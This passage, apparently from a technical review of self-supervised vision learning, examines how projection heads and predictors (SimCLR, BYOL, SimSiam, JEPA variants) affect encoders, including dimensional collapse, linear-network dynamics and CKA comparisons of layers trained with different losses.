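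and infer that a good head passes on what the loss needs, which keeps the first term on the right high, and removes everything else, which keeps the second term low.

The inequality is too weak to support that conclusion. In this chain I(Z₁; R) can't exceed I(Z₁; Z₂), an assumption used in the paper's own proof, so the right-hand side is never more than I(R; Y). But Z₁ lies between Y and R, so it must contain at least I(R; Y) of information about Y whatever the head does. If I(Z₁; R) is 5 bits, I(Z₁; Z₂) is 8 and I(R; Y) is 2, the theorem guarantees −1 bit, while the chain alone guarantees 2. A tighter head can therefore raise the theorem's guarantee without improving the encoder.

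The experiments are better evidence. Ouyang and colleagues restricted the head in three ways. They penalised an estimate of I(Z₁; Z₂), rounded the head's outputs to a few levels, or let only a few of its hidden units be active at once. All three methods raised the encoder's accuracy on every dataset tested. Most gains were between a quarter of a percentage point and two points. The largest were on CIFAR-100, where limiting the active units raised SimCLR from 58.1 to 62.0 per cent and Barlow Twins from 64.2 to 68.2. As the filtering got stronger, accuracy rose and then fell, presumably because a very restrictive head removes some information needed to reduce the loss. These results don't separate filtering from reweighting, since a head that passes on only a few features also weights features very unequally.

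In *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning*, Gupta, Ajanthan and colleagues (2022) measured what a linear head ignores. They split each representation h into a part that affects the head's output and a part in the head's null space, which the head maps to zero. For example, if a head has weights 1 and 0, h = (3, 5) splits into (3, 0), which affects the output, and (0, 5), which does not. In most of their networks, the head reduced 2,048 numbers to 128, so it ignored at least 1,920 directions.

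They then trained linear classifiers on each part. On CIFAR-10, STL-10 and TinyImageNet, the classifier trained on the ignored part alone did better than the one trained on the head's output. On ImageNet, where they used a different training method, it did worse, but still far better than chance. Classifiers trained on the whole representation did best on all four datasets. Much of what makes an encoder useful can therefore lie in directions that don't affect the loss at the end of training.

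### Collapse close to the loss

A contrastive loss prevents complete collapse by pushing the vectors of different photographs apart. The vectors can still vary along only some of the available directions, a milder failure called dimensional collapse. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) found this failure in the output of an ordinary SimCLR network's head. When they trained the same network without a head, they found it in the encoder's output.

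They identified two causes in linear networks. One is strong alteration of the images. In a single layer, the weight along a direction grows or shrinks exponentially. The rate is the weighted variance of the data in that direction minus the weighted variance that the alterations add. If these are 1 and 1.5, the rate is −0.5 and the weight decays towards zero.

The other cause needs at least two layers and operates even when the alterations are weak. Each layer's singular value grows at a rate proportional to its own size times the square of the other layer's. When the layers are balanced, the two values are equal and the rate is proportional to their cube, so a singular value that starts at 0.1 at first grows a thousand times more slowly than one that starts at 1. The smaller singular values fall behind, and the network ends up using few directions. The same multiplication of layers produces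 the progressive weighting in Xue and colleagues' model.

Jing and colleagues then compared several heads by the ImageNet accuracy of the encoders trained with them:

| Head during training | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5 |
| Orthogonal matrix | 52.2 |
| Trained matrix | 61.1 |
| Fixed low-rank matrix | 62.3 |
| None, with the loss on only part of the representation (DirectCLR) | 62.7 |
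| Trained nonlinear head | 66.5 |

Using an orthogonal matrix as the head gave almost no benefit. Such a matrix rotates vectors without stretching or removing any direction, so adding a linear head helps only if it treats directions unequally. A fixed matrix that discards most directions did slightly better than a trained one. Both results fit the reweighting and filter explanations as well as they fit Jing and colleagues' own.

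Jing and colleagues' method, DirectCLR, applies the loss to only the first part of the 2,048-number representation. The other numbers remain useful because of the encoder's last block, which adds its output to its input. The gradient spreads to all channels as it passes back through the block, and the block's input also goes directly into the full representation. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that this block acts as a nonlinear head and that their theory doesn't fully explain why nonlinear heads prevent collapse.

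In *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026) tried a more drastic version by training encoders without a head and holding some of the 512 output numbers at zero. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 52.5 per cent with 32 numbers held at zero and 49.4 per cent with 312. They take this as evidence that a head is more than a bottleneck. But holding the numbers at zero removes information from the representation they tested, whereas a head or DirectCLR removes it only on the way to the loss. The result is therefore evidence against a bottleneck inside the encoder's output, but provides little evidence about one above it.

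In the same study, Manna and colleagues used three datasets to compare how variance was spread over directions in encoders trained with and without a head. Without a head, the encoder's last layer collapsed, but the spread in the layer before it was almost the same as with a head. With a head, the low variances were in the head's own last layer. In both cases, the collapse stayed close to the loss. However, two layers can have the same spread of variance and still represent different things, so this doesn't show that the earlier layers were unaffected.

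Preventing collapse also seems to explain only part of the head's benefit. When Manna and colleagues trained without a head and added a penalty that kept the last layer's weights from shrinking, accuracy on a 100-category version of ImageNet rose only from 45.8 to 46.8 per cent, though the penalty may have left much of the collapse in place. In Jing and colleagues' comparison on the full ImageNet, a nonlinear head added 15 percentage points.

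A head also doesn't always prevent collapse in the encoder. In *Towards the Sparseness of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning*, Song, Su and colleagues (2023) trained SimCLR on STL-10 with two sizes of encoder. With a head, the smaller encoder used all 512 of its dimensions, but the larger one, which had 2,048, still showed some collapse.

### The head as part of the loss

Gupta and colleagues argue that a projector belongs with the loss and not with the network, since users discard both after training. If L(g∘f) is the loss of encoder f with head g, they define the encoder's objective as

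L*(f) = min over g of L(g∘f)

The encoder then has to produce a representation from which *some* head can achieve a low loss. Suppose it outputs two numbers, one for an object's shape and one for its colour, and the alterations change the colour. If the loss applies directly to both numbers, training lowers the loss by suppressing the colour. With a head in between, the encoder can keep the colour because the head can give it a weight of zero. On this view, the head gives the encoder a more permissive objective, which still determines what the encoder learns.

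Joint training and this nested version have the same minimum, so they differ in practice only in the order of the updates. Gupta and colleagues updated the head up to ten times on each batch before updating the encoder once. This raised SimCLR's accuracy from 91.1 to 92.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 with a linear classifier, and from 56.1 to 58.1 per cent on CIFAR-100 with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The gains are consistent with their view but don't establish it, because extra updates to the head might help for other reasons.

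Their results with a random head that training never changed are more informative. Such a head can't search for the best directions in which to apply the loss. The linear-classifier accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Head during training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 54.8 | 35.0 |
| Random, never trained | 90.8 | 63.3 | 46.4 |
| Trained | 91.1 | 68.0 | 50.6 |

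The random head recovered 88, 64 and 73 per cent of the trained head's benefit, similar to the share that Appalaraju and colleagues found on ImageNet. The encoder can apparently adapt to whichever parts of its output the head doesn't use, and keep other information there. The search for a good head, the distinctive part of Gupta and colleagues' definition, would then account for at most about a third of the benefit.

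### What the head contains

These explanations all concern what the head removes or plays down. In *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, Aubret, Triesch and Teulière asked what it represents. Two random crops of one photograph can show different things, such as a mug and food, and they estimate that this happens in about 15 per cent of pairs on ImageNet. Because the loss rewards similar outputs for the two crops, training might lead the network to represent objects similarly if they tend to appear in the same scenes.

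To test this, they needed pictures without scenes, so they took photographs of single objects from a collection called THINGS and removed the backgrounds. They counted how often each pair of object categories appears together in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The combined test, COCO-THINGS, has 736 pictures in 53 categories. For each layer of a network, they averaged the representations within each category, computed the similarity between every two categories, and compared the ranking of those similarities with the ranking of the co-occurrence counts. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau multiplied by 100, which is 100 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

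They also tested how well each layer identifies an object's category from one example. For DINO, a self-supervised method that trains one network to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself, the results were:

| Layer | Agreement with co-occurrence | Category accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 9.0 | 92.9 |
| Head, first block | 21.5 | 92.3 |
| Head, second block | 33.4 | 90.3 |
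| Head, third block | 13.9 | 89.3 |
| Head, final layer | not reported | 86.0 |

Category accuracy declined steadily through the head, as the filter explanation predicts. Agreement with co-occurrence more than tripled, then fell before the end of the head. Four other networks showed the same rise and fall on this test, scoring between 1.5 and 6.5 in the backbone and peaking between 13.7 and 22.3 in the head. When Aubret and colleagues trained networks with heads of different depths, the peak came later in deeper heads, but it was usually not at the last layer.

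The size of the effect depends on the test. On scenes from another collection, ADE20K, DINO's agreement was 19.3 in the backbone and peaked at 22.4 in the third block. On a third test, with about a thousand categories, it was 39.8 in the backbone and 43.3 in the head's first block. The head's figures are the best of several readings within each block, which gives it a small advantage over the backbone. A different measure avoids that problem by testing whether an object lies closer to one from the same setting, such as a kitchen, than to objects from nine other settings. On COCO-THINGS, DINO scored 43.5 per cent in the backbone, 50.3 at the head's second layer and 40.7 at its third.

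A picture of an isolated fork contains no plate, so the association between forks and plates must come from training. The head can't add information about the picture, but it can change which pictures lie close together. It might combine features in a new way, or it might drop finer distinctions and so expose associations that the encoder already represents weakly. The measurements don't distinguish between these two possibilities. They do show that the effect of pairing crops can be easiest to see in the middle of the head, and that the head's output alone would be a poor guide to what training has put in the head.

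Aubret and colleagues also tested whether co-occurrence helps the encoder learn categories. They sorted ImageNet's categories at random into 300 artificial contexts and made some training pairs from photographs of two different categories in the same context. When 30 per cent of the training pairs were of this kind, accuracy rose by up to 5.5 points, but it declined when the share was larger. Because they used ImageNet's labels to make the contexts, part of the gain may come from label information that self-supervised training normally lacks.

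Not every training method produces an encoder that represents categories and a head that represents scenes. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, and on COCO-THINGS its backbone had an agreement of 28.1, three times that of DINO's backbone and close to the peak in DINO's head. CLIP is also larger than DINO and was trained on different data, so we can't attribute the difference to the captions alone.

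## What does a predictor do to the encoder behind it?

In BYOL and SimSiam, the encoder learns almost nothing useful unless training includes a predictor, whereas a projector improves an encoder that would have learned something anyway. Users discard both the predictor and the projector after training, so the finished encoder has no visible sign that training used a predictor.

### Two branches and one predictor

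Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, introduced BYOL at DeepMind. Unlike SimCLR's loss, BYOL's contains nothing that pushes different photographs apart. A training step goes as follows:

1. A program makes two altered views of a photograph, much as in SimCLR.
2. The "online" network passes the first view through an encoder, a projector and a predictor.
3. The "target" network passes the second view through its own encoder and projector. It has no predictor.
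4. The loss is the squared distance between the two outputs after scaling both to unit length. The two views then swap places, and the program adds the second loss to the first.
5. A stop-gradient blocks the target branch, so the loss trains only the online network.
6. The target's weights ξ move slightly towards the online weights θ, by the rule ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ. With τ = 0.996, they cover 0.4 per cent of the remaining distance at each step.

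BYOL grew out of an experiment in which Grill and colleagues trained one network to predict the outputs of a second network, whose random weights never changed. The random network's representation gave 1.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, while the trained network's gave 18.8 per cent. BYOL repeats this improvement continually by updating the target network to follow the network that predicts it. After full training, the encoder reached 74.3 per cent, against 69.3 for SimCLR.

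*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) introduced SimSiam, a simpler version of BYOL. Its two branches share one set of weights, so it needs no slowly moving copy of the encoder. It keeps the predictor on one branch and the stop-gradient on the other.

### Taking the predictor away

BYOL and SimSiam both collapse without the predictor. BYOL's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 72.5 to 0.2 per cent in Grill and colleagues' test, and SimSiam's fell from 67.7 to 0.1 per cent in Chen and He's. Random guessing among ImageNet's thousand categories gives 0.1 per cent. In *Run Away From Your Teacher*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2020) repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and BYOL's accuracy fell from 68.1 to 20.9 per cent. A network with random weights reached 42.7 per cent, so training without a predictor left the encoder worse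 than if it had not been trained.

The stop-gradient is just as necessary. Without it, SimSiam's accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent, even with the predictor in place. BYOL can work without a slowly moving target. Its accuracy fell to 0.3 per cent when the target copied the online network at every step, but recovered to 66.5 per cent when Grill and colleagues also made the predictor learn faster.

The predictor must also be trained. When Chen and He froze SimSiam's predictor at its random starting weights, accuracy was 1.5 per cent. The loss stayed high, so the model had failed to train rather than collapsed. By contrast, Appalaraju and colleagues found that a frozen random projector gave most of the benefit of a trained one. A projector can help just by separating the encoder from the loss, but a predictor has to keep adjusting as the representation changes during training.

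If the loss itself prevents collapse, the predictor matters much less. Adding one to SimCLR changed its accuracy from 69.4 to 69.1 per cent.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, tested whether the predictor's position matters. Ordinary SimSiam reached 66.6 per cent in their setting. Three other arrangements all collapsed and reached 1 per cent:

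- no predictor on either branch
- the same predictor on both branches
- a predictor on one branch, with the encoder's gradient passing through the other branch

A predictor on both branches effectively adds a layer to the encoder, which explains why it doesn't help. The last arrangement has the same parts as SimSiam and differs only in the path of the gradient. The encoder is therefore protected when its gradient passes through the predictor and the target bypasses the predictor.

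Chen and He suggested that the predictor helps by estimating the average representation over all possible alterations of a photograph. But when Zhang and colleagues tried to supply such an average directly, from 10 or 25 altered copies in each batch, the network still collapsed. They also found that a predictor consisting of a single bias, which adds the same learned vector to every input, prevented collapse, so the predictor evidently doesn't need to compute anything complicated to do this.

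### Why the encoder doesn't shrink to zero

*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (Tian, Chen and Ganguli, 2021) uses linear networks to explain the difference. A version of its analysis with one weight in each part is enough to show the mechanism.

Let the encoder multiply its input by u and the predictor multiply the result by p. Suppose that a feature has variance 1 across photographs and that each alteration adds independent noise with variance 0.25. The average of one view times itself is then 1.25, and the average of one view times the other is 1, because the two views share only the feature. In the SimSiam case, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

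- encoder: du/dt = p·u·(1 − 1.25p)
- predictor: dp/dt = u²·(1 − 1.25p)

Both rates become zero at p = 0.8 for any u. This is the best multiplier for predicting one view from the other, because a fifth of the variance in the first view is noise. Once the predictor has learned to multiply by 0.8, the loss no longer pushes the encoder to shrink its output.

Without a predictor, p is fixed at 1, and the encoder's rate is −0.25u. The two views never match exactly, and the only way left to reduce the mismatch is to shrink both outputs, so u decays to zero. The same calculation covers Zhang and colleagues' other controls:

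| Arrangement | Rate of change of u | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No predictor | −0.25u | Collapse |
| Predictor on both branches | −0.25p²u | Collapse |
| Predictor on one branch, gradient through the other | (p − 1.25)u | Collapse, as p settles near 0.8 |
| SimSiam | p(1 − 1.25p)u | u stops changing at p = 0.8 |

The stop-gradient is needed for a similar reason. Without it, the loss is ½u²(1.25p² − 2p + 1.25). The factor in parentheses is never less than 0.45, so reducing u always reduces the loss, for any predictor.

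For full matrices, let W be the encoder, P the predictor, Σₛ the correlation matrix of a view with itself, and Σ_d the correlation matrix of one view with the other. Training can come to rest where

P·W = W·Σ_d·Σₛ⁻¹

For each feature, the matrix Σ_d·Σₛ⁻¹ has an eigenvalue (0.8 in the example) that measures how well the feature survives the alterations. With a predictor, the encoder can represent features with any eigenvalues, because P can have the same eigenvalues. Removing the predictor sets P to the identity matrix, and the equation becomes W = W·Σ_d·Σₛ⁻¹. A nonzero W satisfies this only for features with an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which the alterations never disturb. If the alterations add some noise to every feature, the only solution is W = 0, and it is stable.

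A predictor makes other solutions possible but doesn't guarantee that training reaches them. In the example, u² and p² change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. If both weights start at 1, they settle at 0.8. If u starts at 0.5 and p at 1, u reaches zero before p has fallen to 0.8, and the encoder collapses. A faster predictor reduces this danger, but a very fast one finishes adapting before the encoder has grown much. Weight decay gradually removes the effect of the starting weights, though in this example a decay rate above 0.2 makes collapse unavoidable.

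The constant difference is a form of the balance condition in Xue and colleagues' account of projectors. Tian and colleagues conclude from it that the predictor can't learn to match the two views while the encoder stays useless, because the encoder's weights have to grow along the same directions as the predictor's. This result applies to linear networks whose outputs are not scaled to unit length. BYOL does scale them, so its outputs would collapse by all pointing the same way rather than by shrinking to zero.

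### Setting the predictor by formula

The analysis predicts what a trained linear predictor will look like. Its eigenvectors should line up with those of F, the correlation matrix of the vectors it receives, and with weight decay its eigenvalues should be proportional to the square roots of F's. Tian and colleagues' method, DirectPred, skips the training and sets the predictor to this form:

1. Keep a running estimate of F from recent batches.
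2. Find its eigenvectors and its eigenvalues sⱼ.
3. Build a predictor with the same eigenvectors and with eigenvalues pⱼ = √sⱼ + ε·max(s), where ε is a small constant.

If F has eigenvalues 1 and 0.04 and ε is 0.1, the predictor's eigenvalues are 1.1 and 0.3. Adding ε helps weak directions grow. On ImageNet, an encoder trained with DirectPred reached 72.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.9 per cent for a linear predictor trained by gradient descent and 72.5 per cent for BYOL's usual two-layer predictor.

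DirectPred's predictor contains only a summary of the encoder's recent outputs, with no other information about photographs or the objective, yet encoders trained without a predictor collapse. The predictor's benefit does not come from predicting as accurately as possible. When Tian and colleagues used the predictor that minimised the squared error, accuracy on STL-10, another image collection, was at most 41 per cent, compared with 74 to 75 per cent for a linear predictor trained by gradient descent.

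### A predictor that ends where it began

Wen and Li (2022), in *The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, asked how the predictor prevents dimensional collapse, in which the encoder learns only the most prominent features. They initialized a linear predictor as the identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, and trained only the off-diagonal entries. These entries mix one encoder output into the prediction of another. On three image datasets, the resulting encoders performed about as well as those trained with ordinary predictors.

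The predictor's off-diagonal entries first grew and then shrank, and in many runs the predictor ended close to the identity again. But results were much worse when Wen and Li fixed it at the identity throughout training, so the predictor's changes during training mattered even though its final weights showed little trace of them.

Their explanation uses a small nonlinear network and data with one strong feature and one weak one. Without a trainable predictor, they prove, every neuron learns the strong feature. With one, learning proceeds differently:

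- One neuron gets ahead in learning the strong feature. The predictor then uses that neuron's output to predict what a second neuron will produce in the other view, so the second neuron has less need to learn the strong feature itself. Wen and Li call this the substitution effect.
- The strong feature, now supplied through the predictor, increases the gradient that teaches the second neuron the weak feature. This acceleration effect depends on the stop-gradient and on normalising the outputs.

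Wen and Li disagree with Tian and colleagues about which stage of training matters. Tian and colleagues' theory describes a predictor that becomes symmetric and aligned with the encoder's correlations. The identity matrix fits this description from the start, yet a fixed identity predictor does badly, so Wen and Li argue that the final state can't explain the benefit. Their predictors were also far from symmetric early on, when the encoder was learning most of its features. The objection is convincing about the final state, but it doesn't rule out the one-weight example, where the difference between a trained predictor and one fixed at 1 also arises during training. Wen and Li's proof covers only two features, and their experiments confirm parts of it.

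Removing the predictor after training and testing what remains can show whether the predictor is still needed, but not whether it shaped the encoder during training. To find that out, researchers have to train another encoder with a different predictor, or none, and compare the two. For example, a predictor whose final weights are close to the identity matrix would look irrelevant in the finished network, even though the encoder would have learned much less without it.

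### Predicting what is hidden

In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the predictor has a harder task. A context encoder receives the visible part of an input, and a target encoder receives either the hidden part or the whole input. The predictor must predict the target encoder's representation from the context encoder's. The hidden part may be a region of a picture, some columns of a table or the next frames of a video. Unlike a masked autoencoder, a JEPA predicts only a representation, so it can collapse as BYOL can.

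De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, extended the linear analysis to these systems. They treat the start of training as a contest between a force that makes the encoder's weights grow, which they call the drive, and one that makes them shrink, the decay. In the one-weight example, the drive is p and the decay is 1.25p². The ratio between them is

μ = p / 1.25p² = 0.8/p

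and the encoder escapes collapse if μ is above 1, which means p below 0.8. Doubling the predictor's weights doubles the drive but quadruples the decay, so a predictor that starts with large weights makes collapse more likely.

The researchers tested this in more than 800 configurations of a JEPA with linear encoders, trained on three tabular datasets. When the context encoder received most of the input, starting the predictor with large rather than small weights reduced accuracy, normalised within each dataset, from 0.872 to 0.586. The theory also predicts how many directions of the representation will grow. Across runs, the predicted number correlated with the effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions the representation uses, at 0.91 on two datasets and 0.62 on the third.

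The theory led to ResidualPred, a transformer predictor that starts close to the identity. In transformers, attention mixes information between positions, and the usual random start makes each position average over all the others. ResidualPred adds a large bonus to each position's attention to itself, so that at first it passes information straight through. De Melo Costa and colleagues tested it in I-JEPA, an established system for images, and measured linear-probe accuracy in per cent:

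| Dataset | Standard predictor | ResidualPred |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6 | 68.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.8 | 40.9 |
| STL-10 | 71.3 | 75.3 |
| ImageNet, 100 categories | 37.1 | 42.7 |

Freezing ResidualPred at its starting weights caused the representation to collapse and removed the whole gain. The one-weight example gives the same result. An identity predictor has p = 1 and μ = 0.8, which is just on the collapsing side, so the predictor has to learn a little before the encoder is safe from collapse.

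The initial value of μ is a less reliable guide for nonlinear networks. In a nonlinear JEPA for tables, the standard predictor led to collapse even in configurations that are safe according to the theory. Its loss was 0.000 and its accuracy 28.2 per cent, whereas ResidualPred finished with a loss of 0.457 and an accuracy of 43.3 per cent. An encoder can therefore be very poor even when the loss is very low. The image results also come from fairly short training, and on the full ImageNet the advantage shrank when training lasted three times as long.

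### Preventing collapse with a regulariser

Designers can instead add a term to the loss that penalises collapse directly. SIGReg (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) projects the representations onto many random lines and pushes their distribution along each line towards a standard bell curve. A collapsed encoder puts all its outputs at one point on every line, so the penalty is high. An older method, VICReg, penalises an encoder whose output numbers vary too little or duplicate one another.

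In De Melo Costa and colleagues' linear model, both regularisers weaken the decay, which lets the encoder's weights grow under a predictor that would otherwise have caused collapse. In a short trial on the full ImageNet, the researchers compared SIGReg with a change of predictor:

| Training | Accuracy (per cent) | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 25.2 | 107 |
| With SIGReg | 29.2 | 186 |
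| With ResidualPred | 31.7 | 189 |
| With both | 32.2 | 207 |

Penalizing the representations and initializing the predictor differently had similar effects on the encoder, and doing both added little accuracy. The predictor's design can therefore have some of the same effects as an extra term in the objective, although it doesn't appear in the formula for the loss.

### Changing the predictor after freezing the encoder

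*Semigroup-JEPA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether it still matters which predictor an encoder learned with when a regulariser already prevents collapse. The system learns from videos of simulated objects that fall and bounce under different strengths of gravity. The encoder turns each frame into 256 numbers. The predictor takes the representations of the last 20 frames and the strength of gravity, and predicts the representation of the next frame. In training it makes five predictions in a row, feeding its own predictions back in, and the gradient of the whole sequence reaches the encoder. The regulariser, SIGReg, prevents collapse, so the system has no stop-gradient and uses the same encoder for context and target.

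Liu and colleagues trained one encoder with a GRU, a recurrent network that updates a running summary frame by frame, and another with a transformer. They then froze both encoders, discarded the predictors and fitted a new GRU and a new transformer to each encoder. The test was to forecast 44 frames for a bouncing square, mostly under gravity outside the usual training range. A probe read the square's position, velocity and rotation from the predicted representations. The errors, after subtracting the probe's own error on real frames, were:

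| Encoder's training partner | New GRU | New transformer |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 1.376 | 1.269 |
| Transformer | 1.555 | 1.453 |

The encoder trained with a GRU gave errors about 12 per cent lower, whichever new predictor was attached to it. Errors were lowest when the new predictor was a transformer, even though training with a GRU had produced the better encoder. The benefit of training with the GRU therefore remained in the encoder after the GRU was discarded, and a different kind of predictor could use it.

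The GRU-trained encoder gave lower velocity errors (about 3.8 at the last step, against 4.8 to 5.3) but slightly higher position errors than the other encoder. Liu and colleagues trained each model only once, so another random start might change or even reverse the gap. Some of the gap may also come from the way the original transformer received the gravity value. In joint training, initialising that connection differently closed 38.5 per cent of the difference between the two systems.

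The paper's introduction describes another test whose result seems to conflict with this one. Liu and colleagues took a trained model, replaced either the encoder or the predictor with a fresh one, and trained both parts together again. Replacing the encoder left performance unchanged, while replacing the predictor made it worse, and they attribute the gain to what the GRU predictor had learned. The results may be compatible, because a new encoder could learn a similar representation when trained with an already trained predictor, which can't happen when the encoder is frozen.

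The crossover also suggests that the encoder and predictor in each original pair had adapted to each other, as neighbouring layers had in Yosinski and colleagues' experiments. The GRU and its encoder had an error of 0.380 when trained together, while the same encoder with a new GRU had an error of 1.376 on what appears to be the same measure. Much of the system's accuracy therefore depended on the match between the two parts, and freezing the encoder preserves only one of them.

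## Do different losses change only the last layers?

Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests that a training partner can have a lasting effect on an encoder, but forecasting errors don't show which layers changed. To find out, researchers train one architecture on the same images with different objectives and compare the trained networks layer by layer. One such study compared nine loss functions for classifying photographs and found clear differences only in the last third of the network. Another compared a network that reconstructs images with networks that match views, and found differences from the early layers onwards. Both findings can be right, because the nine losses are different ways of scoring one task, while reconstruction and view matching are different tasks.

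### Comparing layers with CKA

Both studies relied on centred kernel alignment (CKA). For n images, researchers record one layer's outputs from each network in a table with one row per image. Call the tables X and Y. They may have different numbers of columns. After subtracting each column's average, the products K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ are n-by-n tables that record how similar each pair of images is in each network. Linear CKA is

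CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ²) · √(Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²))

This is the cosine similarity between K and L, each treated as a long list of numbers. It is 1 if the two layers have the same pattern of similarities among the images, apart from overall scale, and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common.

Suppose the images are a red cat, a red dog, a blue cat and a blue dog. Network A outputs one number for the species, 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. Network B outputs one number for the colour, 1 for red and −1 for blue. Their CKA is 0. Network C outputs both numbers, and its CKA with A is 0.71. Rotating C's outputs doesn't change the score, but stretching one of them does. If a copy of C multiplies the colour number by three, its CKA with the original C is only 0.78, although a linear probe could read both properties perfectly from either network.

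A measure that ignored stretching would avoid this problem but have a worse one. When a representation has more dimensions than there are images, some invertible linear transformation turns almost any representation into almost any other, so a statistic unaffected by all such transformations can't measure similarity meaningfully. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues showed this in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, the paper that brought CKA to neural networks.

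### Nine losses for one task

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses. The baseline was softmax cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct category. The alternatives were:

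- label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability to the wrong categories
- dropout, which sets a random part of the layer below the output to zero
- a heavier penalty on the weights of the final layer
- a penalty on large scores
- normalisation, which scales each image's scores to a fixed length
- cosine softmax, which scales both the representation and the final layer's weights to a fixed length
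- sigmoid cross-entropy, which treats every category as a separate yes-or-no question
- squared error, which penalises any distance from fixed target scores.

All nine reward a high score for the correct label, and they differ mainly in how they keep the scores from growing without limit.

The researchers then computed CKA between all pairs of blocks in 18 ResNet-50 networks, two for each loss. Each network has 16 blocks. As a baseline, they compared networks trained with the same loss from different random starts. Most of the network was highly similar whichever loss was used. Consistent differences appeared only from about block 13, where networks with different losses were less alike than networks with the same loss. A simpler measurement, the share of activations that are not zero, was also similar for all losses in the first three of the network's four stages. But in the layer just below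 the output, it was 92.8 per cent for softmax and less than 25 per cent for squared error, cosine softmax and normalised scores. The main findings also held for Inception v3, another image network.

The differences late in the network greatly affected transfer. Kornblith and colleagues froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on their last representation for eight other datasets, including Cars, a set of photographs of car models. They also fine-tuned whole networks on each dataset. The accuracies below are in per cent.

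| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Cars, frozen network | Eight datasets, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 86.2 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 0.427 | 56.1 | 86.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 86.3 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 0.461 | 54.7 | 86.4 |
| Heavier final-layer penalty | 77.7 | 0.572 | 50.3 | 86.4 |
| Penalty on scores | 77.7 | 0.601 | 48.3 | 86.2 |
| Normalised scores | 77.8 | 0.517 | 45.4 | 85.2 |
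| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 85.6 |

Softmax had the lowest accuracy on ImageNet but the highest on Cars. Squared error had almost the same accuracy as softmax on ImageNet but was 45 points worse on Cars. After fine-tuning, the two reached 91.3 and 91.4 per cent on Cars.

Class separation explains most of the pattern. It is one minus a ratio, the average cosine distance between images of the same category divided by the average between all images. With softmax, images of the same category are on average 65 per cent as far apart as images in general, compared with about 16 per cent with squared error. If a network gives all sports cars nearly the same representation, they are easy to separate from vans, but much of what distinguishes one model of sports car from another is lost. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between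 class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93.

Changing only the temperature in the cosine softmax loss had a similar effect. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at about 77.6 per cent, but class separation rose from 0.562 to 0.770 and accuracy on Cars fell from 45.1 to 25.7 per cent. However, networks with more separation did better when the researchers retrained the classifier on 40,000 images for ImageNet's original categories.

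In these results, the loss affects the last few blocks of the encoder as well as the head. Kornblith and colleagues argue that this is why fine-tuning, which changes the late layers most, makes the networks nearly equal. Their CKA measurements support this, but the fine-tuning results alone would not, because fine-tuning updates every layer and could also hide differences that began early.

### Reconstructing pixels or matching views

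In *Objectives Matter*, Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023) studied vision transformers with twelve blocks. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and passes them through the blocks in order. In each block, attention layers mix information between patches, fully connected layers process each patch separately, and normalisation layers rescale the values. An extra vector, the CLS token, goes through the blocks with the patches and summarises the whole image.

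The study compared three networks trained on ImageNet without labels. MAE, a masked autoencoder, reconstructs the pixels of hidden patches. DINO and MoCo-v3, a later version of MoCo built for transformers, learn to give similar outputs for different views of the same image.

MoCo-v3 and DINO were very similar until the last three blocks. MAE was very different from both, and its layers matched theirs at different depths. The first quarter of MAE resembled the first half of the other two, and the rest resembled their second half. The differences were greatest in the attention and normalisation layers. MoCo-v3's early and middle attention layers resembled none of MAE's attention layers, while the fully connected layers were much more alike.

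The difference in attention fits what the objectives require. A network needs exact local detail to fill in a missing patch, whereas view matching rewards a summary that stays the same under cropping and recolouring. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) derives a similar difference in theory, with masked reconstruction producing diverse attention patterns and contrastive learning collapsing to global ones. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (2023) found that the later layers matter most in contrastive learning and the early layers in masked image modelling.

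Shekhar and colleagues also tested whether the objective matters more than the architecture. A transformer and a ResNet-50 both trained to match views were consistently more alike than two transformers, one trained to match views and the other to reconstruct pixels. The evidence is weaker for reconstruction, because MAE's transformer and a convolutional network trained the same way were only about as similar, at matching depths, as the two transformers with different objectives. The two reconstruction networks were clearly more similar only when the comparison paired layers at different depths.

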